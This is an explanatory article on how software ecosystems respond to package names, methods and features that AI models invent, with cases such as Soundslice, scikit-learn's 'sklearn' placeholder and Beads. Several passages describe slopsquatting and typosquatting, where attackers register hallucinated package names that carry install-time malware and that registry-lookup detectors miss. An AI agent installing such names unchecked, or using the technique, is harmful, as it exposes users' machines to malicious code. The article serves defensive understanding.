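# How software ecosystems adapt to packages, methods and features that AI models invent

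## What happens when a model invents a package, method or feature?

Programmers use large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to write code, and many other people ask them how software works. The answers sometimes refer to things that do not exist, such as a package (a bundle of code) with a plausible name, a function that a real library lacks, or a menu option that an app has never had. An invented name is any package, method, repository, web address or feature that a model refers to as real but that did not exist when the model wrote it. Researchers also call it a hallucinated name, after "hallucination", the usual word for a fluent but false statement by a model. Models often give the same invented name to many users, so other people notice and react. Some developers have built the missing thing, some defenders have claimed the name so that attackers can't,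 and some attackers have claimed it first.

### How a name can have nothing behind it

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes how likely every possible next token is, given the text so far, then picks one and adds it to the text. No step checks whether a package, method or feature the model names exists, unless someone has connected the model to a search tool or a package index.

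OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains how the result can have the right form but be factually wrong. In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next word across huge amounts of text, without labels showing which statements are true. Errors in spelling and matching parentheses disappear as models grow, because both follow consistent patterns. A pet's birthday cannot be worked out from a pattern, so a model that has not learned it can only produce a plausible date.

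A package name is typically a short lowercase word, often the name of a service joined by a hyphen to a word for what the code does, and a model can learn that pattern. Whether anyone has published a package under one exact name is closer to a person's birthday, an arbitrary fact that the model can't infer from the pattern.

A model could still decline to answer, but Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that training and testing discourage this, because most tests reward a lucky guess and give no credit for admitting uncertainty. OpenAI gives an example from two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The o4-mini model almost never declined and got 24% right and 75% wrong, while gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52% of the questions and got 22% right and 26% wrong. A ranking by correct answers alone would put o4-mini first, although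 it made nearly three times as many errors.

### From a request to an installed package

Most programs rely heavily on code that other people wrote. Developers get it in packages, which are bundles of reusable code. They install each package by name from a registry, a public store such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. In Python, the command `pip install` followed by a package's name downloads the package to the computer. An import statement in the program then makes the package's code available, so the program can call its methods, the named operations that the package offers.

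Suppose a user asks an assistant for a Python script that identifies spam emails. A good answer might use scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning library. The script would contain `import sklearn`, and the assistant would tell the user to run `pip install scikit-learn` first. Both lines are correct, although the names differ. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Distribution package vs. import package* explains that matching names are a convention PyPI does not enforce, and it warns developers against blindly installing a package because they saw its name in an import statement.

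The assistant could mistakenly use scikit-learn's import name in the install command and write `pip install sklearn`. It could also install the right library but then call a method the library does not have, such as one that picks the best classifier automatically.

Until recently a person would have read the answer and typed the command. Now a coding agent often does both: a program in which a model runs commands, installs packages and edits files with little or no human review. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers, found that 90% used such agents at work at least weekly and 68% daily. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 sessions with the company's agent Claude Code, people made about 70% of the decisions on what to do. The agent made about 80% of the decisions on how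 to do it, including which commands to run, and each instruction from a person set off around ten actions. (A model sorted the decisions by reading the transcripts, so the percentages are approximate.)

Agents routinely add packages to projects. Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, examined 33,596 pull requests, or proposed changes to a project, that agents had written on GitHub. They found 53,277 changes to the projects' lists of required packages, 45% of which added a package. However, in Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), a survey of 1,100 developers and other professionals, 60% said they block agents from making system changes without approval. The survey figure doesn't show whether the people who give approval check the spelling and origin of package names.

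### Closed and open namespaces

The consequences of an invented name depend mostly on who is allowed to make it real.

The methods of scikit-learn form a closed namespace, a set of names that only the owner of a product can add to. If the spam script calls a method that does not exist, Python stops with an error message. The same error will occur for every other user who receives the same answer, until the library's maintainers decide to add the method. Features of an app work the same way, because no outsider can add one. The user looks for the button, fails to find it and perhaps writes to customer support. This wastes time and damages goodwill, and some of the harm falls on a company that did nothing wrong.

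On PyPI and npm, as with GitHub accounts and web domains, anyone can claim a name that isn't already taken. Churilov (2026) notes in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* that anyone with an email address can register a package on PyPI or npm, and that neither registry reviews first-time uploads. PyPI describes itself as a place for distributing packages and "not a service for auditing them".

At first, an invented package fails just as an invented method does. The registry has nothing under that name, so the install command returns an error. Once somebody registers the name, the same command succeeds and installs whatever that person uploaded. The uploaded code may run even before the user's program starts. Edge (2016), in *Typosquatting in package repositories*, explained that Python's installer ran a setup script from the package during installation, and that the JavaScript and Ruby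 tools could also execute code at that stage.

A single registry can contain both open and closed names. On npm, an account holder can publish packages under a scope, a prefix made of the @ sign and the account's name, and outsiders cannot add packages there. An invented package inside a company's scope is therefore like an invented method, because an outsider cannot create it. A name that was once taken can also become available. According to PyPI's *Common questions*, deleting a project releases its name to any other user, so the name of a package that existed when an old tutorial was written may be free today.

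### Where the error message stops helping

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes widely about language models, thinks people worry too much about invented methods. In *Hallucinations in code are the least dangerous form of LLM mistakes*, Willison (2025) argues that they are easier to catch than false statements in an essay, which readers notice only if they have the knowledge and patience to check. An invented method produces an error as soon as the code runs. The user can then fix the code or paste the error back into the model, and agents that write and run code in a loop do this without help. Willison is more concerned about code that runs without errors but gives a wrong result.

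This is largely right for closed namespaces, but it does little for someone who asked how to use an app and has no code to run. It can also miss errors in code because, as Willison's own advice on testing suggests, an error appears only when the program reaches the faulty line, and some lines rarely run.

But Willison's argument also covers invented libraries, and there it depends on a condition he doesn't state, that nobody has registered the invented name. A successful install shows only that someone has published something under that name. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui, 2026) describes the same weakness in automatic detectors that look up each imported name in the registry and flag those that are missing. If an attacker has already registered the invented name, the lookup finds it, and the paper calls this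 type of detector "structurally blind". An agent's self-correction fails for the same reason, since it needs an error to react to. Running the code, which is the test Willison recommends, can also run any malicious code in the package.

The typical case is still not dangerous. The five models that Churilov tested invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package names they mentioned, and as long as nobody has registered an invented name, the user gets the harmless error that Willison describes.

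According to Hillah and colleagues, Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation coined the name "slopsquatting" for this attack in April 2025, from "AI slop" and "typosquatting", and the open-source developer Andrew Nesbitt popularised it. On 12 April, six weeks after his post making the case for harmless errors, Willison (2025) quoted Nesbitt's definition on his weblog, in which a model hallucinates a package name "and a bad actor registers it maliciously".

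### Five responses, all older than language models

People who discover an invented name can do one of five things about it, or combine several.

| Response | What it involves | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Build it | Add the missing method or feature, or publish a working package under the name | The product's owner in a closed namespace; anyone in an open one |
| Correct the model | Give it accurate documentation or better training, so that it writes the right name | The product's developers, the model's makers, sometimes the user |
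| Reserve the name | Claim it with a harmless placeholder, known as defensive registration | Anyone, in an open namespace |
| Block it | Refuse to let anyone register the name | The registry |
| Exploit it | Claim the name and attach malware to it | Anyone, in an open namespace |

The music-learning site Soundslice built a feature after ChatGPT wrongly told people that the site already had it. As an experiment, the security researcher Bar Lanyado registered an empty package under the invented name huggingface-cli. Registries and developers had faced the same choices years earlier, when people got names wrong.

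Typosquatting means registering a name close to a real one to catch typing errors. In 2016 the student Nikolai Tschacher tested it on PyPI, npm and the Ruby registry with some 200 packages that reported back to a server and warned users about their mistake. Edge reported that in about two months the packages ran at more than 17,000 internet addresses, and that 43% of the installers had given them administrator rights. Tschacher's program also searched users' command histories for other wrong names they had tried. Many of these were guesses rather than typing errors, either a shortened form of a real package's name or the name of a well-known tool that the registry did not carry. Tschacher registered some of them for the second phase of the test, with good success. When a model invents a package name, the mistake is much closer to these guesses than to a typing error.

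A hostile case followed on npm in July 2017, when someone published about 40 packages with names close to those of popular ones. One of them, `crossenv`, imitated `cross-env` and sent the contents of users' environment variables, where developers often keep passwords and keys, to an outside server. *Typosquatting in package managers* (2025) reports more than 700 affected hosts, but npm's own estimate was far lower. It counted 679 downloads of `crossenv` before the discovery, attributed most of them to mirrors (servers that copy every new package automatically), and estimated at most 50 real installations. Mirrors can inflate the download count of any package with an invented name in the same way.

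Registries then began blocking names. npm's *New Package Moniker rules*, introduced in December 2017, bar any new package whose name differs from an existing one only in punctuation. The rule would have stopped `crossenv`. PyPI refuses names that are too similar to existing projects or that match modules in Python's standard library, and its administrators can prohibit individual names. They have prohibited `requirements.txt`, because people who want to install from a file of that name often leave out part of the command. Similarity rules cannot catch an invented name that resembles no existing package.

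Other developers have registered names that users type by mistake and made them install the intended package. Will Leinweber registered the Ruby package `bundle` in 2011 for people who meant `bundler`. It only installs `bundler`, and it has had 8 million downloads, according to *Typosquatting in package managers*. The developer of Beautiful Soup, a Python library for reading web pages, holds the name `bs4` to keep squatters away and to give people who type it by mistake the library they wanted, according to PyPI's *Dummy package for Beautiful Soup*.

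The best-documented case is the mistake in the spam example, `pip install sklearn`. People typed it so often that the scikit-learn team kept a placeholder package under that name, which installed the real library. According to the project's description on PyPI, the team did this to keep malicious actors from taking the name, since users treat the import name and the project name as interchangeable. By October 2022, the placeholder had about a fifth as many downloads as scikit-learn.

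The placeholder also caused trouble. Users who asked for a particular version of `sklearn` found that it did not exist, and uninstalling `sklearn` left scikit-learn in place. To correct its users, the team scheduled a year of failures, which Estève (2022) announced in *Deprecation of the 'sklearn' PyPI package starts December 1st*. At first, installing `sklearn` failed during the first five minutes of every hour. By the last two months it failed for forty minutes of every hour, and since 1 December 2023 it has always returned an error with instructions to install scikit-learn instead. Users who cannot fix the mistake at its source can still turn the error off with a setting. Deleting the placeholder would have defeated its purpose, because PyPI would then have made the name available to anyone. The team has to keep the name for as long as people or models keep writing it.

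## When have developers built what a model invented, and was it wise?

The scikit-learn team kept a wrong package name working because so many people typed it. Since 2025 a few developers have done much the same for models' mistakes, by adding the invented method, command or feature to their own products. They worked in closed namespaces, so no attacker could claim the invented names first. Few of them have written about it, and the most detailed first-hand accounts come from a music website, a database company, a company that makes tools for coding agents, and the developer of a task tracker that agents use.

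### An importer for guitar tablature

The music-learning site Soundslice has a scanner that turns a photograph of sheet music into notation that users can play back and edit. Soundslice's founder, Adrian Holovaty, reads the scanner's error logs to see which images it handles badly. *Adding a feature because ChatGPT incorrectly thinks it exists* (Holovaty, 2025) describes how screenshots of ChatGPT conversations began to appear in those logs.

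The screenshots showed ASCII tablature, a way of writing guitar music in plain text. Each string is a row of hyphens, and a number on the row marks the fret to press. Soundslice had never supported the format, and its scanner could not read it. For weeks Holovaty did not know why people were uploading it, until he tried ChatGPT himself and got instructions to create a Soundslice account and import the tablature there to hear it played.

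In TechCrunch's *ChatGPT hallucinated about music app Soundslice*, Holovaty said the uploads added little to storage or bandwidth costs. The main harm was "reputational", because new users arrived expecting something the site didn't do. The team considered putting disclaimers all over the product, then decided to build an importer and mention it in the scanner's on-screen text. The importer had been near the bottom of the list of software Holovaty expected to write in 2025. He does not say in his post how long it took to build or how many people ChatGPT had misled, beyond "a steady stream of new users".

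The importer does less than ChatGPT's advice implied. According to Soundslice's guide, it brings in every note as a quarter note, in C major and 4/4 time, and ignores bends, chord names and lyrics. Soundslice calls the import "just a first step" and expects users to clean up the result in the site's editor. Much of this is due to the format, since ASCII tablature doesn't record how long each note lasts. People sent to Soundslice by ChatGPT can now play a song back, but the rhythm will usually be wrong until they correct it by hand.

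### A method, an installer and a hundred subcommands

Instant, a database company, had a single method, `tx.update`, for both adding records and changing existing ones. Models kept writing `tx.create` to add records, so the company added that method too. Niki, a programmer who blogs as Tonsky, tells the story in a short post, *Gaslight-driven development*. To gaslight people is to make them doubt their own memory, and the joke in the title is that models write as though the method had always existed, until the developers give in and add it. 404 Media used the same phrase about Soundslice in *ChatGPT Hallucinated a Feature, Forcing Human Developers to Add It*, and thought Soundslice might be the first case of its kind.

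Tessl, which makes tools for coding agents, found its invented feature through a web search. *How we turned AI hallucination into a product feature* (Oza, 2026) describes how, before a launch, the company rehearsed what a hurried new user might do, such as asking Google how to install Tessl. Google's AI Overview, the generated summary above the search results, gave two methods. One used npm. The other was a one-line command that downloaded an installation script with curl, a program that fetches files from web addresses, and immediately ran it. Tessl did not officially support the curl method.

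A colleague replied that the installer was already live, though unofficial. The team finished the script and made it official within a day, and the work led to some improvements in how Tessl packages its software.

The unfinished installer makes the case harder to classify. Google's model may have produced the command because many tools offer a similar one, which is Oza's explanation, or it may have picked up some trace of the real installer. The installer also explains why the work took only a day, since only the last part remained. Tessl was also lucky that the command used an address on its own domain. If the summary had named an unregistered domain, anyone could have registered it and served their own script.

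Steve Yegge, a veteran programmer and blogger, took the practice much further with Beads, a task tracker for coding agents. It stores tasks and the links between them so that an agent starting a new session can see what earlier sessions left unfinished. Yegge (2025) presented it that October in *Introducing Beads*, and by his account the idea took about fifteen minutes of design discussion with Claude. Claude also suggested features that Yegge thinks no human would have included. In an interview with Software Engineering Daily, he gave the example of a link that records which task an agent was working on when it discovered another.

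Agents use Beads by typing commands. When Yegge saw an agent try something that Beads didn't support, he made it work. In his essay *Software Survival 3.0*, quoted by Willison (2026), he wrote that after four months Beads had more than 100 subcommands (the words that follow a program's name and select an operation). Each had many subcommands of its own, along with aliases (second names for the same operation) and alternative ways of writing the same instruction. Yegge wrote that he had set out to "make their hallucinations real, over and over", until nearly every guess by an agent was correct, and that agents now need much less prompting to use the tool. He calls this "Desire Paths" design, after the tracks that people wear across a lawn where the planners laid no path, which a designer can then pave.

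These accounts are weak evidence. None compares failures before and after the change, or reports how many people used the addition. Developers who built a feature that a model had invented and regretted it, or who decided against building one, have less reason to write about it. Oza and Yegge also had products to promote. None of the four cases concerns a web API, the set of addresses through which one program requests data from another, although models invent those too.

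Other developers have changed their tools for agents where no model had invented anything. Mistral's *Spaces*, for example, describes a command that showed a menu. An agent could not press the arrow keys to choose from it, so the obvious fix was an option to state the choices in the command itself. The motive resembles Yegge's, but here the developers could see the fault in their own design without relying on a model's invention.

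### What a repeated guess is worth

Niki defends `tx.create` by arguing that models have seen millions of other APIs (here, the sets of methods that libraries offer) and suggest the most obvious option, which every developer would also think of first. If so, a model's wrong guess helps predict what future human users will expect. Someone who comes to Instant from another database will probably look for a method with "create" in its name, even without using a model.

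ReadMe's *What LLMs Tend to Hallucinate When API Docs Are Incomplete* (2026) describes a web API whose documentation lists one address for users and one for accounts, both in the same form, and never mentions billing. A model asked about billing will often invent an address in that form. ReadMe, which sells documentation software, recommends listing every resource in an index. But if the service does offer billing at an address that breaks the pattern, the model's wrong guess also reveals an inconsistency that will confuse people.

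Developers who misuse a library rarely report it. As Niki points out, they tend to blame themselves, read the documentation and fix their code, so the library's maker may never learn that they had a problem. A model will repeat a beginner's mistake whenever it is prompted, so a maker can give several models a routine task without the documentation and count the methods in their answers that don't exist. This test also works before the library has any users, when names are very easy to change.

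Logs from real work are another easily available source. Juri, a developer who works on the build tool Nx, describes reading agents' logs to see where they struggled. People who have worked on a project for a long time forget how much they know about it, and an agent that starts with none of that knowledge struggles where a new colleague would. In Juri's experience, changes that help agents tend to help people too.

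The test measures convention, but a maker also needs to know about demand. If most answers contain `tx.create`, then most newcomers will probably expect it, but the count doesn't measure how many newcomers there are. Soundslice had evidence of demand instead. It could see from its logs that real people wanted to hear their music, but the choice of format was largely ChatGPT's. A chatbot that answers in text will write guitar music in a notation that fits into text, and some of the people who arrived with ASCII tablature might have been just as happy with another format. ChatGPT had therefore partly created the demand that Soundslice then met. Tessl acted on a single search result and relied on its staff's knowledge of how other tools install.

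The benefit of building what a model invented depends on who tries to use it. An agent usually recovers from a missing method by itself, as Willison argued, so an alias saves it only one failed attempt. A guitarist on Soundslice had no error message to learn from and no way to fix the problem, so the importer helped each user far more.

### Letting a false claim set the priorities

Holovaty was not sure he had done the right thing. He was happy to add a tool that helps people, but felt that "our hand was forced in a weird way" and asked whether developers should build features in response to misinformation. Because of a false statement, he had moved a project from near the bottom of his list to the top and delayed other work.

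Several programmers on the discussion site Hacker News thought this was nothing new. Salespeople also promise customers features that don't exist and leave the developers to deliver them. Holovaty told TechCrunch that the comparison was apt. It breaks down at one point, however, because a company can tell its own salesperson to stop. Soundslice had no such control over ChatGPT. When Willison linked to Holovaty's post, he remarked that building the importer was easier than convincing OpenAI to somehow patch the model. (Developers do have other ways to correct a model, which the next section takes up.)

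The best defence of Soundslice's decision is that the origin of a request doesn't determine its merit. Once people are arriving with tablature, the company can weigh their demand like any other feature request. Oza adds that many hallucinations are wrong or infeasible, and that following them blindly would be irresponsible. This seems right but incomplete. Turning down an ordinary feature request does little harm, while Soundslice would have kept disappointing new users for as long as ChatGPT kept sending them. The developer still decides, but under pressure from an error that someone else made and could fix.

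### When a wrong call should fail

Supporting a method that a model invented can also do harm that none of the four accounts discusses, because the method may not do what its name implies. In many databases, creating a record fails if one with the same identifier already exists. A method such as Instant's original `tx.update`, which either adds or changes a record, should succeed in that case. If a developer made "create" simply another name for such a method, a program that relied on the failure would silently overwrite the old record.

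An error message would have been better, because the program would have stopped and the user or the agent would have looked up the right method. Instead, the program runs and silently damages data. Developers can fix this by giving the new method the behaviour that its name implies in other products, and testing it. This is still a small job, but it takes more than one line of code. Where a name means different things in different products, it's safer to let the call fail with an error message that gives the correct method.

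### Interfaces that only grow

Every accepted guess makes a product larger. Beads is an extreme case, with 100 subcommands. Yegge's defence, quoted by Willison, is that the complicated interface "isn't for humans; it's for agents". An agent doesn't have to memorise the list, because it types what seems natural and the command works.

However, some evidence suggests that agents have trouble with crowded interfaces too. MemNexus' *What AI Agents Actually Do When They Use Your CLI* (2026) reports tests of three agents on the company's own command-line tool, which has more than 14 groups of commands. (Claude wrote the report and a person edited it.) One difficulty was telling apart similar commands, such as `recap` and `digest`. The company first wrote a special help page for agents, but they mostly used the ordinary help text instead. It then added a short pointer to the similar command in each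 command's ordinary description. In the second round, two of the agents found the pointers and could explain the difference without opening the special page. The company ran only a few types of task and published no success rates, so this is closer to an anecdote than an experiment. It does suggest that near-duplicate commands make a tool harder for agents to use, and that a short cross-reference can sometimes make a new command unnecessary.

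A tool can avoid some of the clutter by accepting an alias without listing it in the help text. Agents that guess the alias succeed, and agents that read the help see only the main name, but maintainers still have to know about everything the tool accepts. Yegge told Software Engineering Daily that he has to keep the entire surface of Beads and his other project in his head, and that he sometimes has to ask a model how part of his own software works. Accepted guesses also become very hard to withdraw, even though accepting one takes only minutes. In the same interview, Yegge recommended pruning features aggressively but said he couldn't break Beads any more because people depended on it.

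The best-known attack on Beads, Armin Ronacher's *Agent Psychosis*, is aimed at developers who let many agents write code with hardly any review. Ronacher, an open-source developer who writes as mitsuhiko, puts the tracker at 240,000 lines of code, calls its quality "abysmal", and complains that it keeps growing in complexity and is almost impossible to uninstall. He never mentions the commands that Yegge added to match agents' guesses, and a careful developer could accept such guesses in a small, well-reviewed program. Yegge called the code "garbage" in the interview because he had fallen a month behind on reviewing it, though he also said that Beads had far more test code than program code. Since Beads is the only large example of a developer building what agents guess, it's hard to tell how much of its bulk comes from accepted guesses and how much from the way Yegge produced the rest.

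Aliases last a long time even in tidy projects, as the scikit-learn team found with `sklearn`. An alias inside a library is easier to retire than a package name, because nobody else can claim the alias once it is gone. The library's developers can print a warning for a few versions and then remove the alias. By then, though, tutorials and public code may contain it, and models trained on them will have more examples to reproduce than earlier models had.

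### New designs and new models

Niki says the method fails for anyone who is trying to do something new and unique, because models won't "get it". A guess drawn from existing products can only resemble them. Instant is a mild example. It had a single method for adding and changing records, which was a small simplification, and by following the models' guess it adopted the more common arrangement of two.

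AI coding agents already put new products at a disadvantage. Microsoft's *Why AI coding agents keep using deprecated CLIs and SDKs* (2026) describes what happens when a company replaces a command-line tool with a better one. Developers start to switch, but agents keep choosing the old tool because their training data contains ten years of tutorials and answers about it and perhaps six months of material about its successor. The old tool is real, not invented, but the same bias towards the familiar affects anyone who departs from common practice. If enough makers respond by adding the familiar names, there will be even fewer examples of anything else.

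Niki answers this worry by asking how many developers are really doing something new, and whether an API is the right place to be clever. For names, this is mostly persuasive. Several Python libraries load an image with a function named `imread`, a name familiar from the older program Matlab. Someone designing a library today might prefer `read_image`, which is clearer to a beginner, but the gain is small and users of the other libraries already know `imread`. A product can do something original and still use ordinary names. The argument is weaker when the unusual interface is the point of the product, because an alias that lets users keep their old habits will also keep them from learning the new approach. In that case, the maker does better to let the guessed name fail and explain why.

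Guesses also vary between models and over time. In MemNexus' tests, one agent sometimes read the tool's source code when asked what the tool could do, and another got stuck at a question it couldn't answer. A developer who watches only one agent may build for its quirks, and new versions can then make the work pointless. Yegge expects this to happen to parts of Gas Town, his system for running many agents at once. He told Software Engineering Daily that people at Anthropic saw much of it as a workaround for faults in their model. He said about half of the roles he had assigned to agents were such workarounds, and he expected to drop them as models improve. Some of the aliases in Beads may also become unnecessary.

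Developers can guard against this by waiting to see whether the same guess appears in several companies' models and again in their next versions. If it does, it probably rests on a convention that human programmers share, and conventions change slowly. A guess that only one model makes is a poor reason to change a product, unless that model is already sending users to the product, as ChatGPT was with Soundslice.

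### Working out two decisions

As an illustration, suppose a library's maker asks four models to write a routine piece of code, fifty times each, without showing them the documentation. Of the 200 answers, 60 use the same missing method, all four models produce it, and its meaning is clear. If users and their agents write this type of code 2,000 times a month, about 600 attempts fail. Nearly all of them recover within a minute. One failure in a hundred leads to a support question that takes the maker 15 minutes, which adds up to an hour and a half a month.

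An alias would take four hours to write, test and document, and six hours a year to maintain.

Suppose that chatbots send 40 people a month to a website for a feature it lacks. Building the feature would take six weeks, or 240 hours, and maintaining it would take five hours a month. The feature would raise the share of these visitors who become paying customers from 1% to 5%.

| | One-line alias | Six-week feature |
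|---|---|---|
| Building | 4 hours | 240 hours |
| Upkeep for three years | 18 hours | 180 hours |
| Total cost | 22 hours | 420 hours |
| Return if the guess lasts three years | 54 hours of support | about 58 customers |
| Return if the guess stops after one year | 18 hours of support | about 19 customers |

The alias is an easy choice. If models keep making the guess, the maker saves a net 32 hours and users save about 360 in total. If new models stop making it after a year, the maker loses four hours, but users still save about 120. Only a serious mismatch between the name and its behaviour would make this a bad decision.

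Whether the feature is worth building depends on facts the maker doesn't have yet. At $75 an hour it costs $31,500, so each extra customer would have to bring in about $550 if models keep claiming the feature exists, and more than $1,600 if they stop after a year. Customers are unlikely to bring in either amount on a site with cheap subscriptions. Before committing six weeks, the maker could post a notice that the feature doesn't exist, with a button for people who want it, and count the clicks for two months. Meanwhile, the maker can check whether the newest models still make the claim.

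If a smaller version took two weeks to build, needed half the upkeep and won the same customers, the total would fall to 170 hours, and each customer would have to bring in only about $220. Soundslice made this kind of compromise with its importer, which reads the notes but leaves the rhythm to the user.

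## How can developers correct a model instead of changing their product?

Soundslice could build a simple version of the feature that ChatGPT had invented. OpenCage, a German company that sells a geocoding API, could not do the same. Its API turns place names into coordinates and vice versa. OpenCage wrote on its blog in 2023 that in January new users had begun naming ChatGPT on the sign-up form as the way they had heard of the company. Within two months such users were arriving steadily, but many made only a few requests on the free trial and then stopped.

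When OpenCage asked, a few users said its service didn't work. ChatGPT had been generating false claims that OpenCage could locate a mobile phone from its number alone, along with Python code for doing so. People wrote to customer support about this every day. OpenCage did not publish how many users ChatGPT had misled or how many hours its staff worked on their queries.

OpenCage could not have made the claim true, because a phone's number does not reveal where the phone is. Locating a phone takes an app that runs on it and has the owner's permission, as OpenCage (2022) explained seven months before ChatGPT came out. That post responded to YouTube tutorials that made the same false claim. The script in the tutorials worked out the country from the number's dialling code, sent the country's name to OpenCage and got back a point in the middle of the country, so every Indian phone appeared to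 be in the same place. OpenCage is sure that ChatGPT picked up the claim from these tutorials. The tutorials had brought the company a few frustrated sign-ups, and ChatGPT made the problem "several orders of magnitude bigger".

Sometimes building the feature a model invented wouldn't help. Gadget Review's *AI Chatbots Are Giving Out Your Real Phone Number* reports that Gemini gave out software engineer Daniel Abraham's WhatsApp number as PayBox's customer service line. PayBox has no support line on WhatsApp, and if it opened one, Gemini could still send customers to Abraham.

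### Waiting for the next model

OpenCage's 2022 post publicly corrected the error, but ChatGPT repeated it anyway. The post may have come too late, since the first version of ChatGPT knew little about anything after 2021. Model developers stop collecting training data well before they release a model. A developer who worked on Google's Gemini tools put the gap at six to twelve months in a talk that Conffab's *Building SDKs in the Agentic Era* summarises. A correction published after one model's cutoff has to wait for the next model, and even then the training data may contain more copies of the error than of the correction.

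An assistant that searches the web can find a correction much sooner, provided that it runs a search and the right page ranks well. About a week after OpenCage's second post, The Decoder's *Company wins customers via ChatGPT* reported that ChatGPT made the false claim only when the prompt included "opencage", and suggested that OpenAI might have fixed the error. This evidence is anecdotal, because ChatGPT's answers vary between attempts.

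Even a company that trains its own model can struggle to correct it. Google replaced its software development kits (SDKs), the packages that programs use to call its Gemini models, but Gemini kept writing code for the old ones. In *Closing the knowledge gap with agent skills*, Schmid and McDonald (2026) tested Google's models on 117 requests for code that calls Gemini and counted any answer that used an old SDK as a failure. Gemini 3.0 Pro and Flash each passed 6.8% of the time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 28%.

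Google's remedy was a skill file, a text file of instructions that an agent loads for a type of task. It lists the current models and SDKs, gives short examples and links to the documentation. With the file, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed Google's test 96.6% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Google's new Gemini API Agent Skill patches the knowledge gap*. The test checked only which SDK the code used, so some passing programs may still not run.

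A skill file corrects what the model reads without changing the model. Most methods available to smaller companies do the same.

| Method | Who must act | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Public correction | The product's maker, then the model's developer or a search tool | At a later model release, or as soon as a search finds it |
| llms.txt file | The maker, then whoever points an agent to the file | When an agent fetches it |
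| Rules file or skill file | Usually the user, sometimes with a file from the maker | In the agent's next session |
| Documentation inside the package | The maker | When the user installs that version |
| Error message with the right name | The maker | At the next failed call, once the user has that version |
| Redirect from an invented page | The website's owner | At the next visit |

### Old calls and invented calls

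Gemini's mistake differs from ChatGPT's claim about phone numbers because the old SDKs were real. Similarly, the SciPy library once had a function called `scipy.histogram`, which its developers removed in favour of `numpy.histogram`. A model that still writes the old name is using information that used to be correct. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study of eight Python libraries in which models used deprecated calls, which the developers had marked for replacement, at rates of 25% to 38%.

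Outdated calls are easier for a maker to deal with than invented ones, even though the user may see the same error message. The maker already has a complete list of the names it removed, so it can keep an old name working for a while or write a specific error message for it. To find invented names, someone has to read logs or test models.

Vercel's *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals* points out that a model may also suggest new functions to someone whose project still uses an older version. Newer training data makes outdated calls rarer but makes this error more common for anyone who hasn't upgraded.

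*The Library Version Your Coding Agent Remembers Wrong*, a blog post from June 2026, argues that a model with outdated knowledge needs to see what has changed as well as what exists today. A notice of the change isn't enough by itself, however. Ashik and colleagues gave 11 models a short description of each of 270 real changes to Python libraries and asked for code that used the new version. Only 43% of the programs that took up the change ran successfully. When the researchers added the full documentation, 66% did. Prompting the models to reason first or to check their own code raised the rate by a further 11 points or so. The models were fairly old, among them CodeLlama and GPT-4o-mini, and newer ones would probably do better.

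### Files written for agents

Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the AI company Answer.AI, proposed llms.txt in 2024. It is a plain text file at a fixed address on a website, with a title, a short summary and a list of links to the most important pages. An agent can read it instead of working through the whole site. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) notes that agents are not obliged to read the file.

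Hardly any agents read llms.txt files. *We Analyzed 137K Sites* (Linehan, 2026) examined traffic to 137,210 domains that use analytics from Ahrefs, a marketing software company. About 28% had an llms.txt file, and 97% of those files received no requests in May 2026. AI tools never requested a missing file, which suggests that they fetch one only when a link or an instruction leads them to it. Many llms.txt files would not help much even if agents read them. Common Crawl analysed 584,107 and found that software had generated about two thirds from templates and that 23% contained no links.

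These figures come mostly from ordinary websites. The case for llms.txt is stronger for software documentation, because coding agents are among the file's few regular readers. Anthropic's Claude Code fetched it more often than any AI search engine or chat assistant in Linehan's data. There is little evidence, however, on whether the file changes the code that agents write. In *How to turn Claude Code into a domain specific coding agent*, Ishfaq (2025) gave Claude Code a tool for reading the llms.txt files of LangGraph, a library for building agents. Scores rose by about 10 percentage points, but the test covered only three tasks, with three attempts at each. The agent typically opened one page and stopped before it reached the details.

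A short guide to LangGraph in a rules file worked better, and the two together worked best. A rules file is a text file in a project, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that the agent loads at the start of every session. Ishfaq's guide listed common mistakes, including calls that models confused with those of other libraries.

Vercel, the company behind the web framework Next.js, got an even larger effect when it tested an agent on functions too new to be in the model's training data. Without documentation, the agent passed 53% of the tests. Vercel then supplied the documentation as a skill file, but the agent did not open it in 56% of cases and the pass rate stayed at 53%. An explicit instruction to use the skill raised it to 79%. Finally, Vercel put an 8-kilobyte index of the documentation in AGENTS.md, where the agent would see it without having to decide to open it, and the agent passed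 every test.

In March 2026, Next.js' *AI Agent Evaluations* reported that all 12 combinations of model and agent scored higher on a set of 21 tasks with the documentation than without it. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 71% to 100%, and Kimi K2.5 from 19% to 52%. These are a company's tests of its own product, and each task accounts for nearly five percentage points.

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026), an academic study, seems to contradict them. It tested four combinations of agent and model on 438 programming tasks from real Python projects. Model-written rules files slightly lowered the share of tasks the agents solved. Files written by the projects' own developers, available for 138 of the tasks, raised it by 2.4 points. Neither change was statistically significant, but the model-written files increased the cost by 20% or more.

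The two results are compatible because they come from different tasks. Vercel tested functions that were missing from the model's training data. Gloaguen and colleagues tested ordinary bug fixes and new features in Python, and they suggest that rules files may mostly repeat what models have already learned. Their agents did follow specific instructions, using the package installer uv 1.6 times per task when the rules file mentioned it and less than once per hundred tasks when it didn't. (This comparison exaggerates the file's effect, because the projects that mention uv are also the ones that use it.) A line in a rules file should therefore help stop agents from writing one wrong name, but a general description of the project probably won't.

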